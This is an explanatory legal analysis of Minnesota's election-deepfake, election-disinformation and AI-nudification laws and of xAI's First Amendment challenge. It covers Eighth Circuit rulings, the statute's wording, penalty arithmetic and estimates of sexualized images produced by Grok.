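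On March 9, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the full Eighth Circuit to rehear the appeal. The court refused, according to *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page that the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, has kept up to date. The firm adds that the case is now on hold for possible coordination with X Corp.'s suit. More than three years after Minnesota passed the law, neither case has produced a ruling on whether it violates the First Amendment. But Judge Frank has already cited Provinzino's version of the delay ruling, when he refused xAI an emergency order in July 2026.

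### False statements about who can vote

On October 21, 2025, the day before the argument in *Kohls*, three other Eighth Circuit judges heard a challenge to Minnesota's law on election disinformation, § 211B.075. In the 60 days before an election, the law prohibits people from sending out information they know is materially false with the intent to stop someone else from voting. Violations are gross misdemeanors. The attorney general, county attorneys and anyone injured by a violation can also sue for damages and a penalty of up to $1,000, or ask a court to stop the speech in advance.

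The plaintiff, the Minnesota Voters Alliance, campaigns on election integrity. It tells people that felons cannot vote until they finish their whole sentence, including supervised release. Minnesota law lets them vote as soon as they leave prison, but the Alliance believes the state constitution forbids this. After the Alliance sued, Anoka County counterclaimed for damages and an order to stop the Alliance from breaking the law. The trial court dismissed the Alliance's claims and refused a preliminary injunction.

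On August 20, 2026, the Eighth Circuit reversed the refusal to grant an injunction and ordered one for the Alliance and its members. Judges Gruender and Kobes heard the case with Judge Stras, who wrote the opinion. Standing was easy to establish because the county was already suing. The harder issue was whether the First Amendment protects the group's statements if they are false.

Minnesota proposed to separate opinions about who should be able to vote, which it agreed were protected, from statements about who is eligible, which anyone can check. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) rejected the distinction. He relied on *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), in which the Supreme Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. Whether a man has the Medal of Honor is also easy to check, and the justices still held that the lie had some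 constitutional protection. Stras added that the dispute was partly legal, since the Alliance cited the state constitution and the government cited a statute, and that the government could not make it a crime to disagree with its position.

The state also compared the false statements to fraud, which the First Amendment does not protect. Stras answered that fraud requires a victim who relied on the lie. Under § 211B.075, a speaker could be guilty even if nobody believed the statement. He found no long tradition of punishing false statements about voting that would justify treating them as a new category of unprotected speech.

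Stras is less convincing on *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision. In a footnote, the justices said they did not doubt that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Stras took this to mean that states may do so when the prohibition is consistent with the First Amendment. On that reading, states learn almost nothing from the footnote, because any law about speech is allowed if it is consistent with the First Amendment.

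Because the law singled out speech by its content, Stras applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that protecting voters from confusion may be a compelling interest, but he thought the state had a better way to protect them. Minnesota has the name and contact details of every felon on supervision, so it could call, text or email them with the correct rules. He also found the law oddly one-sided, because it would punish the Alliance for an advertisement that wrongly told felons they could not vote, but not for one that told 16-year-olds they could.

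The law also allowed a court to block speech in advance if there was a "reasonable basis to believe" that the speaker intended to violate it. An order issued a few weeks before an election could last until voting ended, even if the speaker later won the case. Stras called this a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

The Alliance won in part, but it lost its claim that words such as "impede" and "interfere" were too vague. Stras replied that people of ordinary intelligence understand them. X Corp. will have to address that reasoning when it argues that the terms "realistic" and "reasonable person" in the deepfake law are too vague.

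### The 2014 precedent and the deepfake law

Much of Stras's reasoning comes from an earlier case about Minnesota elections. Two local groups that opposed school-funding measures had challenged a law against false campaign material about ballot questions. The law applied to people who knew a claim was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Anyone could file a complaint with a state office, which could impose a civil penalty of up to $5,000. Criminal prosecution could follow.

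Beam (2014), in *281 Care Committee, et al v. Ross Arneson, et al*, held that the law failed strict scrutiny. He wrote that the usual answer to political falsehood is for opponents to correct it, which he called "the tried and true buffer and elixir". The state had said it was common sense that lies distort elections, but he wanted evidence that the law was necessary. The law could also do damage, because a campaign could file a weak complaint just before the vote, forcing its opponent to deal with lawyers and news coverage. He noted that between 2001 and 2010, officials in Ohio, which had a similar system, found 90 violations and dismissed 420 complaints, 260 of them for lack of probable cause.

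Beam did not think the law's state-of-mind requirement solved this problem, because an opponent could still accuse an honest speaker of lying and tie them up in proceedings, even if the speaker won in the end. The 2026 decision goes further, because § 211B.075 failed even though it was narrower than the 2014 law. It required actual knowledge, an intent to stop someone from voting, and a statement made close to an election.

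These decisions make the election deepfake law harder to defend. It too regulates political speech by its content and allows people other than prosecutors to sue. Its "reasonably believed" standard for injunctions closely resembles the wording that Stras treated as a prior restraint. Given what Beam wrote, the law's requirements of intent and of knowledge or recklessness will help the state less than they would in most criminal cases.

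Minnesota can still argue that a deepfake is different from an ordinary false statement. Someone who reads that felons cannot vote may look up the rule, but someone who has apparently watched a candidate confess to a crime may see no need to check. The state also cannot text a correction to everyone who saw a video with 100 million views. And a damaging fake of a real person resembles defamation, which states may punish.

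The state will need evidence that corrections do not work. It submitted declarations from two experts who said so, but one of the declarations, by Professor Jeff Hancock, cited academic work that did not exist. Hancock had used ChatGPT to help draft it. Provinzino excluded the declaration on the day she denied the injunction, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute.

### Comparing the two 2026 decisions

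The Alliance sued in federal court in 2023, the year the legislature passed the disinformation law, as the docket number on Stephens, Seaton and Dickey's *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Principal Brief* (2024) shows. A county was trying to enforce that law against it. Franson, by contrast, had waited through one election season and most of another, and no official had threatened her. The Eighth Circuit was therefore consistent in 2026 when it was strict about delay and also protected political speech.

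The two opinions are harder to reconcile on standing. Both appeals were about preliminary injunctions, but Colloton required a "clear showing" and rejected Kohls's arguments for lack of evidence, while Stras assumed the Alliance's allegations were true and called the requirements "lenient" and "forgiving". The Alliance would probably have had standing under either approach because of the counterclaim. Kohls might have done better before Stras's panel, since he had alleged that the law would discourage people from sharing his work.

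The difference may reflect the judges as well as the facts, because no judge sat on both panels. But *Kohls* is not a sign that its panel cares less about political speech, because Judge Benton, who joined Colloton's opinion, had also joined Beam's in 2014.

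## What the 2026 nudification law prohibits

The nudification law regulates the software that makes an image, and a company can owe a penalty even if nobody publishes the result. The campaign for the law began with a case in which, as far as the victims could tell, nobody had published the images. The Eighth Circuit's election cases, by contrast, concerned people who publish something false.

### The women behind the bill

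In June 2024, Molly Kelley learned that a close family friend had used photos from her social media to create pornographic images and videos of her, according to MPR News' *Minnesota poised to become first in the nation with AI nudification ban* (2026). He had done the same to about 80 Minnesota women, many of whom she knew.

Three of them testified before a House committee on February 19, 2026, and the Minnesota Attorney General's Office summarizes their testimony in its August brief against xAI. The man had been Kelley's husband's best friend for 20 years. She was six months pregnant when she found out, and was so anxious about where the images might be that she stopped going to work. Jessica Guistolise said the man had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account. When she goes out to dinner, she still wonders who in the room knows about the pictures. Megan Hurley missed two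 months of work and went into debt while she recovered and helped notify the others.

Kelley could not find a law that would let her sue. According to The 19th's *Minnesota passes the nation’s first ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the images were apparently stored only on the man's computer, so laws against sharing such material, including the federal Take It Down Act of 2025, did not help her. Possessing the images was not a crime either, because none of the women was a minor. Kelley concluded that the law had to cover the creation of such images, and State Senator Erin Maye Quade took up the issue. "The harm is not in the dissemination, it's in the creation," Maye Quade told reporters about an early version of the bill, according to Government Technology.

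Supporters also had a practical reason to target toolmakers. RAINN, a main backer of the bill and the nonprofit that runs the National Sexual Assault Hotline, told legislators that more than half of victims do not know who made the images. Those victims cannot sue the creator, but they may be able to identify the company behind a popular app.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Minnesota House Bill HF1606* (2025) was filed on February 25, 2025, ten months before Grok's image editing caused an international outcry and made Grok the bill's best-known target.

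### The images from Grok

In December 2025, X began letting users edit pictures with Grok and post the results in one click. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, then estimated how much of the output was sexual. It drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8, according to The New York Times (2026). Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that Grok made about 4.6 million images in that period.

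The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that CCDH counted 12,995 sexualized images in the sample, or 65%. Applying that share to the full 4.6 million gave an estimate of 3,002,712. CCDH also found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, which scaled up to an estimated 23,338.

With a sample this large, the sampling error in the three-million figure is only about 1%. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on 101 images, and sampling error alone could put the true total anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000. Some images may also be misclassified, because CCDH relied partly on AI to sort them and a child's age is hard to judge from a picture. The estimate is not a count of violations of Minnesota's law, because "sexualized" is a broader category than "nudified" and the total does not separate edited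 photographs of real people from pictures of invented ones.

Two other analyses also found large numbers of sexualized images. The New York Times took 525,000 images that Grok had posted from January 1 to 7, used one AI model to find those of women and another to identify which were sexual, and checked a selection by hand. It estimated that Grok posted at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women over nine days, or about 200,000 a day. CCDH's estimate is roughly 270,000 a day, but it also includes men and children. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) examined more than 20,000 images and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. About 2% showed someone who appeared to be 18 or younger. That is four times CCDH's share for children, but it includes 18-year-olds and images that were not sexual.

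X restricted the feature on January 14, but the separate Grok app went on producing such images of real people, according to Engadget. In its complaint against Minnesota, xAI says that in 2026 alone it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for such reports. It also counted 244 arrests. xAI cites these figures as evidence that it enforces its rules, while the Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites them as evidence of how often people use the tool for abuse.

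Five children have brought a class action over images that they say users made with Grok Imagine, and two Arkansas families have sued on behalf of their daughters. SpaceX has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses in these and other cases.

### Passage

RAINN presented the three-million estimate to another House committee on March 26, without naming Grok. The House passed the bill on April 23 by 132 votes to 1, and the Senate passed it on April 29 by 65 to 0. Governor Tim Walz signed it on May 7, and it took effect on August 1, two months before the Eighth Circuit paused it.

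The one opponent, Representative Drew Roach, called the images "vile" but objected that the bill targeted a manufacturer instead of the people who commit the abuse. He also said it would not stop anyone who knew how to make a fake without such a tool, according to the Minnesota House of Representatives' *Ban on nudification technology passes House by wide margin*. The bill's House sponsor, Jessica Hanson, replied that the state does pursue perpetrators but that existing law is too weak to catch many of them.

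Roach was right that the law does not make a person liable merely for using a nudification service. Some official descriptions obscure this. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office, in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026), called it a law "banning the publication of AI-nudified images", but the law does not prohibit publishing an image. A separate bill, the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 5271* (2026), proposed to make nudifying an image of another person a crime. The legislature posted it on May 8, the day after Walz signed HF 1606.

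### The wording of the ban

The law, as published by the Minnesota Legislature, applies to anyone who "owns or controls a website, application, software, program, or other service". They must not "allow a user to access, download, or use" the service to nudify an image or video, and must not nudify one on a user's behalf.

A defendant might argue that "allow" implies some awareness. A landlord who allows smoking, for example, usually knows that tenants smoke. But the ban on nudifying an image for a user does not use that word. Grok Imagine generates pictures on xAI's systems in response to a request, so a court could find that xAI itself does the nudifying.

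The law defines "nudify" as altering or generating an image so that it depicts an intimate part not shown in "an original unaltered image or video" of an identifiable person. A person is identifiable if she or someone else can recognize her. The bill originally covered only "altered" images. The final version adds "generated", which makes the law easier to apply to fakes that software creates from scratch. It is less clear whether the law applies when a user types a celebrity's name without uploading an image, because the definition still refers to an original image.

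The result must also be realistic enough for a reasonable person to believe that the intimate part belongs to the person shown. This condition is narrower than the similar one in the election deepfake law, which requires viewers to believe that a person really said or did what the clip shows.

The nudification law uses the criminal code's definition of "intimate part". According to the Minnesota Legislature's *2025 Minnesota Statutes* (2025), the term covers the buttocks, inner thigh, groin and primary genital area, as well as the "breast of a human being". The code uses this list in its chapter on sexual assault, where it helps to define which unwanted touching is a crime. The list makes sense there because grabbing a stranger's inner thigh is an assault even through clothing. In a law about pictures, the same list covers body parts that people commonly show at the beach. The list is not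 limited to women's breasts, and the nudification law does not require the body part to be bare.

The 2025 bill used a narrower definition than the final text, taken from the state's 2023 law that lets victims sue over sexual deepfakes. That law counts only the genitals, the pubic area, the anus and a woman's exposed nipple. If the legislature had kept it, most of the arguments about swimwear and shirtless men would disappear. Maye Quade seems to have had the narrower idea in mind when she explained an early version of the bill. FOX 9's *‘Nudification’ fines in Minnesota eyed by lawmakers over privacy invasion* reports her saying that users could still give someone purple hair but could not make the person naked.

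A separate clause bans advertising or promoting a nudification service. It applies to every "person", so an influencer who recommends an app could violate it without any stake in the business. The 19th reported that investigations by several news organizations found Meta continued to let such apps advertise on Facebook and Instagram. It is unclear whether a platform that carries an advertisement "promotes" the product, and the law leaves intact whatever protection Section 230 gives platforms.

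The law exempts services that require the user's "technical skill" to nudify an image, which it defines as the "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment" by a human who controls the output. RAINN consulted technology companies to avoid covering general-purpose products, and this exemption protects standard editing tools such as Photoshop, according to The 19th. The exemption depends on the skill the service requires, so a professional illustrator who writes elaborate instructions for an image generator would not make it exempt if a 12-year-old could get a similar result with one sentence.

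The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $500,000 "for each unlawful access, download, or use". The money goes to services for crime victims. Davis and Pampuch (2026) note in *Act Summary* that another law passed the same year changed which state account receives the money. This way of counting fits a website better than an advertiser, because an advertisement is not an access, a download, or a use.

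People depicted in the images can also sue. They can recover up to three times their actual damages, including for mental anguish, plus punitive damages and lawyers' fees, and they can ask for a court order. Minnesota's courts can hear such a case if either side lives in the state. A woman in Duluth could therefore sue an out-of-state company over an image that a user in Ohio made, although constitutional limits on a state's power over outsiders would still apply.

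### What the law leaves out

The law has no state-of-mind requirement, so a single prohibited image is a violation regardless of what the company knew. Whether the First Amendment permits such liability is a separate question.

The law also has no exception for consent, unlike the election deepfake law. This matters less in private lawsuits, because someone who asked for a picture is unlikely to sue over it and would struggle to prove damages. But the attorney general could seek the penalty without a complaint from the person depicted.

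xAI also complains that the law has no "safe harbor" for companies that try in good faith to prevent prohibited images (Fortune, 2026). A good filter would not be a defense, though it could persuade a judge to set a penalty well below the $500,000 maximum.

### Five cases

If an office worker uploads a colleague's staff photo and receives a realistic nude, the law plainly covers the service that made the image, and this is the kind of case the legislature had in mind. xAI accepts that Minnesota may try to stop people from spreading such pictures without consent, and its own rules forbid users to nudify real people. But it argues that the state has a different interest when only the user who requested the picture sees it. Minnesota replies that the service has already shown the image to someone by giving it to that user, and that the injury to the colleague's dignity and privacy occurs then.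 Kelley's experience supports the state, because she suffered badly even though there was no evidence that the man had shared anything.

The two sides disagree more about politicians. xAI gives the example of an image that turns a male politician into a satirical, shirtless strongman. If the original photo shows him in a suit and the result looks real, the law appears to cover it, because a man's chest is arguably the "breast of a human being". Elizabeth Nolan Brown read the law this way in an August 2026 column for the libertarian magazine Reason, citing a fake image that Donald Trump posted of himself, JD Vance and others swimming in the Lincoln Memorial reflecting pool.

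Minnesota's brief gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. It argues that the law exempts all parody and satire, because nobody would take them for fact. It also describes the strongman picture as acceptable "so long as it is generated without the use of automatic tools", which suggests that making it with Grok would be illegal. The wording of the realism test weakens the first argument, because a viewer may know that a senator never fought in a boxing ring and still believe that the bare chest in the picture is his.

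There is more agreement that the law covers swimwear. If an adult uploads a photo of herself in a winter coat and asks to see herself in a bikini, the result shows her inner thighs, which the photo did not, and her consent is irrelevant. Brown and xAI both object that the law prohibits a service from doing this. Minnesota does not deny it and defends the result. In its brief, the state distinguishes a swimmer who chooses to be photographed in a Speedo from a clothed person whom software depicts in one, and says the law protects people from exposure they did not choose. The woman in the bikini example did choose it. For cases of consent, the state answers that an adult who wants a revealing picture of herself can take one with a camera, and that the law only denies her a dangerous tool. On that view, a swimwear shop that let customers try on its products virtually could owe up to $500,000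 for each use.

The law does not cover an obvious cartoon, such as a drawing of the governor as a naked cherub, because no reasonable person would think the body was really his. xAI objects that the law has no exception for realistic images with political, artistic or journalistic value. Brown mentions a *South Park* parody with a fake video of Trump wandering naked through a desert, which Mike Masnick of Techdirt had suggested the law might cover. Context may make the joke clear, and the *Kohls* decision helps Minnesota here because the Eighth Circuit held that a parody label can show viewers that a video should not be taken as fact. But Kohls added his label when he posted the video. An image generator delivers its picture before anyone has written a caption, so a company wanting the same protection would probably have to put the label on the image itself.

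In the last case, someone spends an evening making the same fake nude of the same colleague by hand in Photoshop. The picture could be identical and hurt her just as much, but Photoshop's maker would not be liable, because this kind of editing takes skill. Minnesota presents the exemption as protection for human creators, while Roach saw it as a gap in the bill. The state can reasonably answer that few people have the skill or patience to do this to 80 women. The exemption is harder to apply to a program that offers both manual tools and AI features that follow typed instructions. If one of those features could nudify a photo without skill, the program's maker could not rely on the difficulty of doing it by hand.

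### The $50 billion figure

xAI's lawyers gave a calculation of what the law could cost. If a company's users created 100,000 prohibited images, it could owe "an eye-popping $50 billion dollars", as Washington Examiner's *Musk’s xAI sues Minnesota over nation’s first AI ‘nudification’ law* (2026) quotes them. The multiplication is correct:

100,000 images × $500,000 = $50,000,000,000

The calculation assumes the maximum penalty for every image. At $500 an image, the total would be $50 million. The calculation also assumes one violation per image, but the law counts each unlawful "access, download, or use". A user might make ten pictures in one session, or make one and then download it, and the text has no rule for counting violations in either case.

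The 100,000 images are also hypothetical. That number is only about 3% of CCDH's estimate of three million images in 11 days, but CCDH counted images from all over the world, and the law does not specify what connection to Minnesota an image must have before the attorney general can seek a penalty. Minnesota has about 0.07% of the world's population. If its residents made the same share of the three million images, they would have made about 2,100. The maximum penalty would then be about $1 billion, on the generous assumption that every sexualized image met the law's definition.

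At the maximum rate, 1,000 violations would cost $500 million, roughly what SpaceX has reserved for its lawsuits over Grok and other claims. A court might never impose anything close to that, but a company deciding whether to offer a tool in Minnesota can't know in advance what rate a judge would choose.

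## xAI's request to block the nudification law

### The complaint and the emergency motion

xAI sued Attorney General Ellison on July 27, 2026, five days before he could start seeking the $500,000 penalties. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the lawsuit, lists the First Amendment as its only legal basis. xAI makes two claims under it. One is that the law restricts speech according to its content and cannot survive strict scrutiny. The other is that the law is overbroad, which would make it invalid for everybody.

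Minnesota's lawyers also read the complaint as challenging the law as applied to xAI. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office answered that nobody had applied the law to the company yet, and that the state may certainly do so when Grok Imagine produces sexual images of children, which the First Amendment does not protect.

X Corp. made more legal arguments against the election deepfake law, including ones based on vagueness, Minnesota's constitution and Section 230. Section 230 would be harder for xAI to use, because it protects services from liability for content that other people supply, and Grok generates its images itself.

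xAI's complaint includes harmless uses of Grok Imagine, such as restoring family photographs or making a dinosaur coloring page for a kindergarten class. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion* (2026) replies that the ban does not apply to dinosaurs. The political examples help xAI more because the law might cover them. Gizmodo's *xAI Loses Legal Battle Against Minnesota Nudification Law, War Rages on* mentions one, a picture of Illinois Governor JD Pritzker and former New Jersey Governor Chris Christie as sumo wrestlers.

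On July 29, xAI asked Judge Frank for a preliminary injunction before the law took effect, or for a temporary restraining order if Minnesota would not agree to hold off. It asked him to stop enforcement only against xAI. Its evidence was one declaration and a copy of a company policy, according to the state's August brief.

Frank refused the temporary restraining order on July 31. xAI had filed its motion nearly three months after Governor Walz signed the law and three days before it took effect on August 1. Frank (2026) wrote in *Order* that such a delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". He had told the two sides to discuss keeping the status quo so that he could hear the motion on a normal schedule, but they could not agree. He therefore ordered quick briefing and a hearing on August 19.

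### The Justice Department's filing

On August 18, the day before the hearing, the US Department of Justice filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give a court its views in a lawsuit to which it is not a party. It argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry, according to *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban* (Constantin, 2026). The department did not ask Frank to grant the injunction.

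The federal laws in the comparison include the Take It Down Act, which requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, according to Gizmodo's *DOJ Throws Support Behind xAI's Fight Against Minnesota AI Nudification Ban*. The Justice Department also connected its argument to the Trump administration's campaign for fewer AI rules, warning states against "excessive measures" while the country is "in a race with adversaries" over the technology.

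The comparison could help xAI if a court applies strict scrutiny, because Minnesota would have to show that no less restrictive measure would work as well. But a duty to remove images helps only after someone has posted an image and a victim has found it, so the act did not help Molly Kelley. Minnesota's lawyers compared laws on dissemination to setting out buckets in a flooding room instead of stopping the leak.

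The department's point about industry and national security is less relevant to the First Amendment. A judge could consider it as part of the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction, but it is no reason to think the law restricts protected speech. It is also different from arguing that federal law overrides Minnesota's, which xAI has not done.

### The hearing and the refusal

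At the hearing on August 19, xAI's lawyer Robert Dunn argued that the law needed exceptions for consent, art and parody. "The state would punish xAI for allowing a user to nudify themselves," he told Frank, according to Gizmodo. Assistant Attorney General Janine Kimble replied that terms of service banning nudification are not enough while users can still produce the images.

The state also cited research finding that about 95% of deepfakes and manipulated images are sexually explicit and made without consent. That figure supports the legislature's general view of the problem but does not measure how people use Grok Imagine, which also makes many ordinary pictures. Neither side gave Frank a breakdown of the tool's output.

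Ellison moved to dismiss the lawsuit the same day. He argued that xAI cannot sue on behalf of its users and has no free-speech interest of its own, according to MLex's *xAI can't sue Minnesota over nude deepfake ban on behalf of users* (2026). Both sides then asked Frank to postpone the hearing on that motion until he ruled on the injunction, and he agreed.

Frank denied the preliminary injunction on September 4 because xAI had not shown irreparable harm and the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reports that he mentioned the financial and psychological damage to people in the fake images. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* quotes him as weighing the harms "without hesitation".

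Frank did not rule on the First Amendment question or assess whether xAI was likely to win, which is the first of the four factors for a preliminary injunction. He called the constitutional issues "complex" and wrote that they "deserve, and will receive, full consideration". He expected to reach them soon, because the state's motion to dismiss raises them directly. Frank postponed the question of whether the case has enough merit to continue, though Gizmodo took the ruling as a sign that it does.

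A plaintiff who fails to show irreparable harm cannot get a preliminary injunction, however strong the rest of the case is, so a judge may stop there. Weighing the harms to each side is harder without looking at the merits. Suspending a valid law would harm Minnesota greatly and protect no right of xAI's, but the state has no legitimate interest in enforcing an invalid one. Frank could still point to the injuries of the people in the images, which xAI did not dispute and which are real whether or not this law is a constitutional way to prevent them.

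### Was xAI too late?

Walz signed the law on May 7, and xAI sued 81 days later. Frank wrote that if the company had "genuinely feared irreparable harm", it would have acted more quickly.

Ellison's lawyers compared xAI's timing with that of the lawsuits against Minnesota's ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Walz signed that ban on May 26, and it was also due to take effect on August 1. Opponents sued on May 19, a week before the signing, and again on May 27 and June 3. Both sides had time to argue fully, and the court ruled on July 27, the day xAI filed its complaint. The state accused xAI of "manufacturing an unnecessary emergency" in a difficult case.

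The state also relied on *Kohls v. Ellison*, in which the Eighth Circuit held that Mary Franson's delay counted against her request to block the election deepfake law. The court found that her delay undercut the "sense of urgency that ordinarily accompanies a motion for preliminary relief" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit*, 2026). In his July order, Frank cited the trial court's ruling in that case but introduced it with "cf.", which lawyers use for an analogy.

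The analogy is loose because Franson waited more than 16 months, with the law in force for most of that time, while xAI waited less than three months and sued before the law took effect. The "reasonable diligence" requirement comes from *Benisek v. Lamone*, a 2018 Supreme Court decision that is even further from xAI's case. The plaintiffs there waited six years to ask for a preliminary injunction against Maryland's congressional map.

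On appeal, xAI disputed Frank's finding that it had delayed, according to a Reuters report published by MPR News as *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The report does not explain the company's argument, but an obvious one would be that the law could not hurt anyone before August 1. The state objected that xAI had identified no irreparable injury between May and July, but the company had little to identify because Ellison could not have sought a penalty then.

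Minnesota's better argument is that xAI knew the effective date in May and could have obtained a decision before it. That is a fair complaint about how xAI treated the court and its opponent, but it is weaker evidence that the company had nothing to fear from the law, since a party that sues late can still be harmed.

### Money, speech and irreparable harm

Besides citing xAI's delay, the state argued that the company's main injury was financial, and courts do not usually treat lost money as irreparable. xAI had warned of penalties and said that changing Grok could cost it money and users. Ticong (2026) reports in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Frank found the company had not shown those losses were likely to happen soon.

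Ellison's lawyers called the losses "readily compensable with damages", but it is unclear who would pay those damages. States are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, and xAI is suing Ellison only to stop him from enforcing the law. If the law drove away customers and a court later struck it down, the company would probably never recover the money from Minnesota. The Eighth Circuit held in *Iowa Utilities Board v. FCC*, a 1996 case about telephone regulation, that the threat of a loss nobody can recover counts as irreparable harm. xAI would still have to prove that the loss was likely, and the state said that the company's single declaration gave no figures.

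Free-speech plaintiffs have another argument that does not depend on money. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), employees of an Illinois sheriff said they had lost their jobs, or might lose them, because they did not support his party. Justice William Brennan wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms "for even minimal periods of time" is an irreparable injury. For example, a newspaper that a court wrongly silences during an election cannot publish the same edition to the same voters a year later.

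For years, plaintiffs could cite that sentence to argue that irreparable harm followed automatically once they showed that a law probably violated the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit rejected that argument in *Maixner v. Eidsness* (2026), which the Minnesota Attorney General's Office relied on. The trial judge had found that the plaintiffs were likely to win, and presumed that they met the other requirements because the case involved the First Amendment. The Eighth Circuit reversed, holding that "a separate inquiry into irreparable harm is required". The plaintiffs had not presented enough facts to show such harm. The court gave no opinion on whether they were likely to win.

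*Maixner* can be reconciled with *Elrod*, because Brennan was writing about people who faced a real loss of their freedoms when they went to court. *Maixner* requires a plaintiff to prove that such a loss is happening or likely. xAI might prove this with a list of lawful pictures that Grok had begun refusing to make for people in Minnesota, and an estimate of how often it refused.

The state also argued that any speech at stake belongs to Grok's users, not to xAI. If so, the company cannot rely on *Elrod* to show an injury of its own. A court would view the injury differently if it considered image generation to be xAI's speech or let xAI defend its users' rights. Whether xAI faces irreparable harm therefore depends partly on the First Amendment questions that Frank left for later.

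Minnesota also compared xAI's position with that of immigration detainees whom the government had rushed to distant states, often without letting them contact a lawyer. The detainees were worse off, but hardly any free-speech plaintiff could meet a test based on their situation, and neither *Kohls* nor *Maixner* requires plaintiffs to meet one.

### How Grok changed in Minnesota

Ticong reports that by the time Frank ruled, xAI said it had disabled Grok's ability to nudify images for users in Minnesota and had added other restrictions to Grok Imagine there. The company also said that moderation of image-editing prompts from Minnesota users had increased by more than 10%.

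Those changes hurt xAI's case for an injunction, because a company that has switched off the feature is less likely to owe penalties for it. Frank took the changes into account. Ellison's lawyers had already argued that any loss must be small, because xAI admitted it could turn the feature off selectively.

But the changes may be the injury. If Grok used to edit pictures to show a consenting adult in a swimsuit and no longer does because she lives in Minneapolis, the law has prevented a lawful picture even though no one has been fined. xAI could have left the feature on to prove that it faced penalties, risking $500,000 for each violation. Courts allow people to challenge laws before they are enforced partly so that they do not have to choose between breaking a law and keeping quiet.

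The 10% figure is hard to interpret. If Grok had been blocking or altering 100 of every 1,000 editing requests from Minnesota, a 10% increase would bring the number to 110, and the extra ten could be attempts to undress a classmate or just edits to holiday photos. The total also depends on how many Minnesotans tried to make nudified images in August, which news coverage of the law may have affected.

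xAI's own rules already forbade users to nudify real people, so it may seem odd that there was anything left to disable. One explanation is that the filters had not been working well. Another is that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part includes the inner thigh and arguably a man's chest, so complying with the law meant blocking pictures that xAI had allowed. The first explanation helps the state and the second helps xAI, and both may be true.

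### The order of October 2

xAI filed its notice of appeal on September 4, within hours of the ruling. Filing an appeal does not suspend a law, so the company needed another order to stop enforcement in the meantime. Federal appellate rules normally require a party to ask the trial judge first. Frank refused this request too, and stood by his findings on delay and irreparable harm, according to Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI 'nudify' law during appeal*. It was his third refusal in six weeks.

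On Friday, October 2, after the law had been in force for two months, the Eighth Circuit granted xAI's request to block it, which Frank had refused. Minnesota had urged the appeals court not to intervene, while xAI told it that Grok Imagine has "rigorous protections" against sexualized images of real people. Frank's September 4 ruling still stands while the judges review it, so CBS News overstated the effect of the one-sentence order when it wrote that the appeals court had "overturned" his decision.

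News reports do not name the judges who issued the order or mention how they voted. Three judges usually decide such a request, and different judges may decide the appeal.

The reports also leave unclear whom the order protects. CBS News wrote that the court had paused enforcement of the law, and Konnath (2026) reported for Law360 that the court had blocked Minnesota from enforcing the ban. Read literally, both descriptions would cover every company. But in its original motion, xAI asked for protection only for itself, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to issue injunctions broader than the plaintiffs need. The order therefore probably protects only xAI, leaving Minnesota free to enforce the law against other companies.

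An injunction would not fully protect even xAI. It would normally bind only Ellison, the sole defendant, and people acting with him. The law also lets people depicted in the images sue, and they are not parties to the case. A woman whose picture Grok had altered could apparently still sue xAI in state court, where the company could raise the First Amendment as a defense.

xAI could also face penalties if the state eventually wins, because courts have not settled whether officials may then seek them for violations that took place while an injunction was in force. Justices John Paul Stevens and Thurgood Marshall disagreed about this in *Edgar v. MITE* (1982), and the Supreme Court did not resolve it. A cautious company might therefore keep Grok's Minnesota restrictions in place. None of the reports on the October order mentions whether xAI has lifted them.

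### What the unexplained order suggests

An appeals court weighs nearly the same four factors for a request like xAI's as a trial judge does for a preliminary injunction. In *Nken v. Holder* (2009), which concerned a stay, a closely related form of relief, the Supreme Court said the two most critical factors were a strong showing of likely success and irreparable harm.

A stay suspends a lower court's order. Frank had issued no order that the Eighth Circuit could suspend, so xAI needed the appeals judges to issue their own injunction pending appeal against a state law, which many judges consider a bigger step than a stay.

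Eighth Circuit judges sometimes explain such decisions. In January 2026, Judges Bobby Shepherd and David Stras suspended an injunction that limited federal immigration enforcement in the Twin Cities. They wrote that the injunction was "unlikely to survive" the government's appeal, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eighth Circuit Suspends Injunction Related to Federal Immigration Enforcement in Minnesota* (2026). Unlike that order, the one-sentence order for xAI doesn't show which of the four factors mattered most.

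If the judges applied the usual test when they granted the injunction, they thought that xAI faced irreparable harm, although Frank had just found that it had not shown any. They must also have been unconvinced that 81 days was too long to wait.

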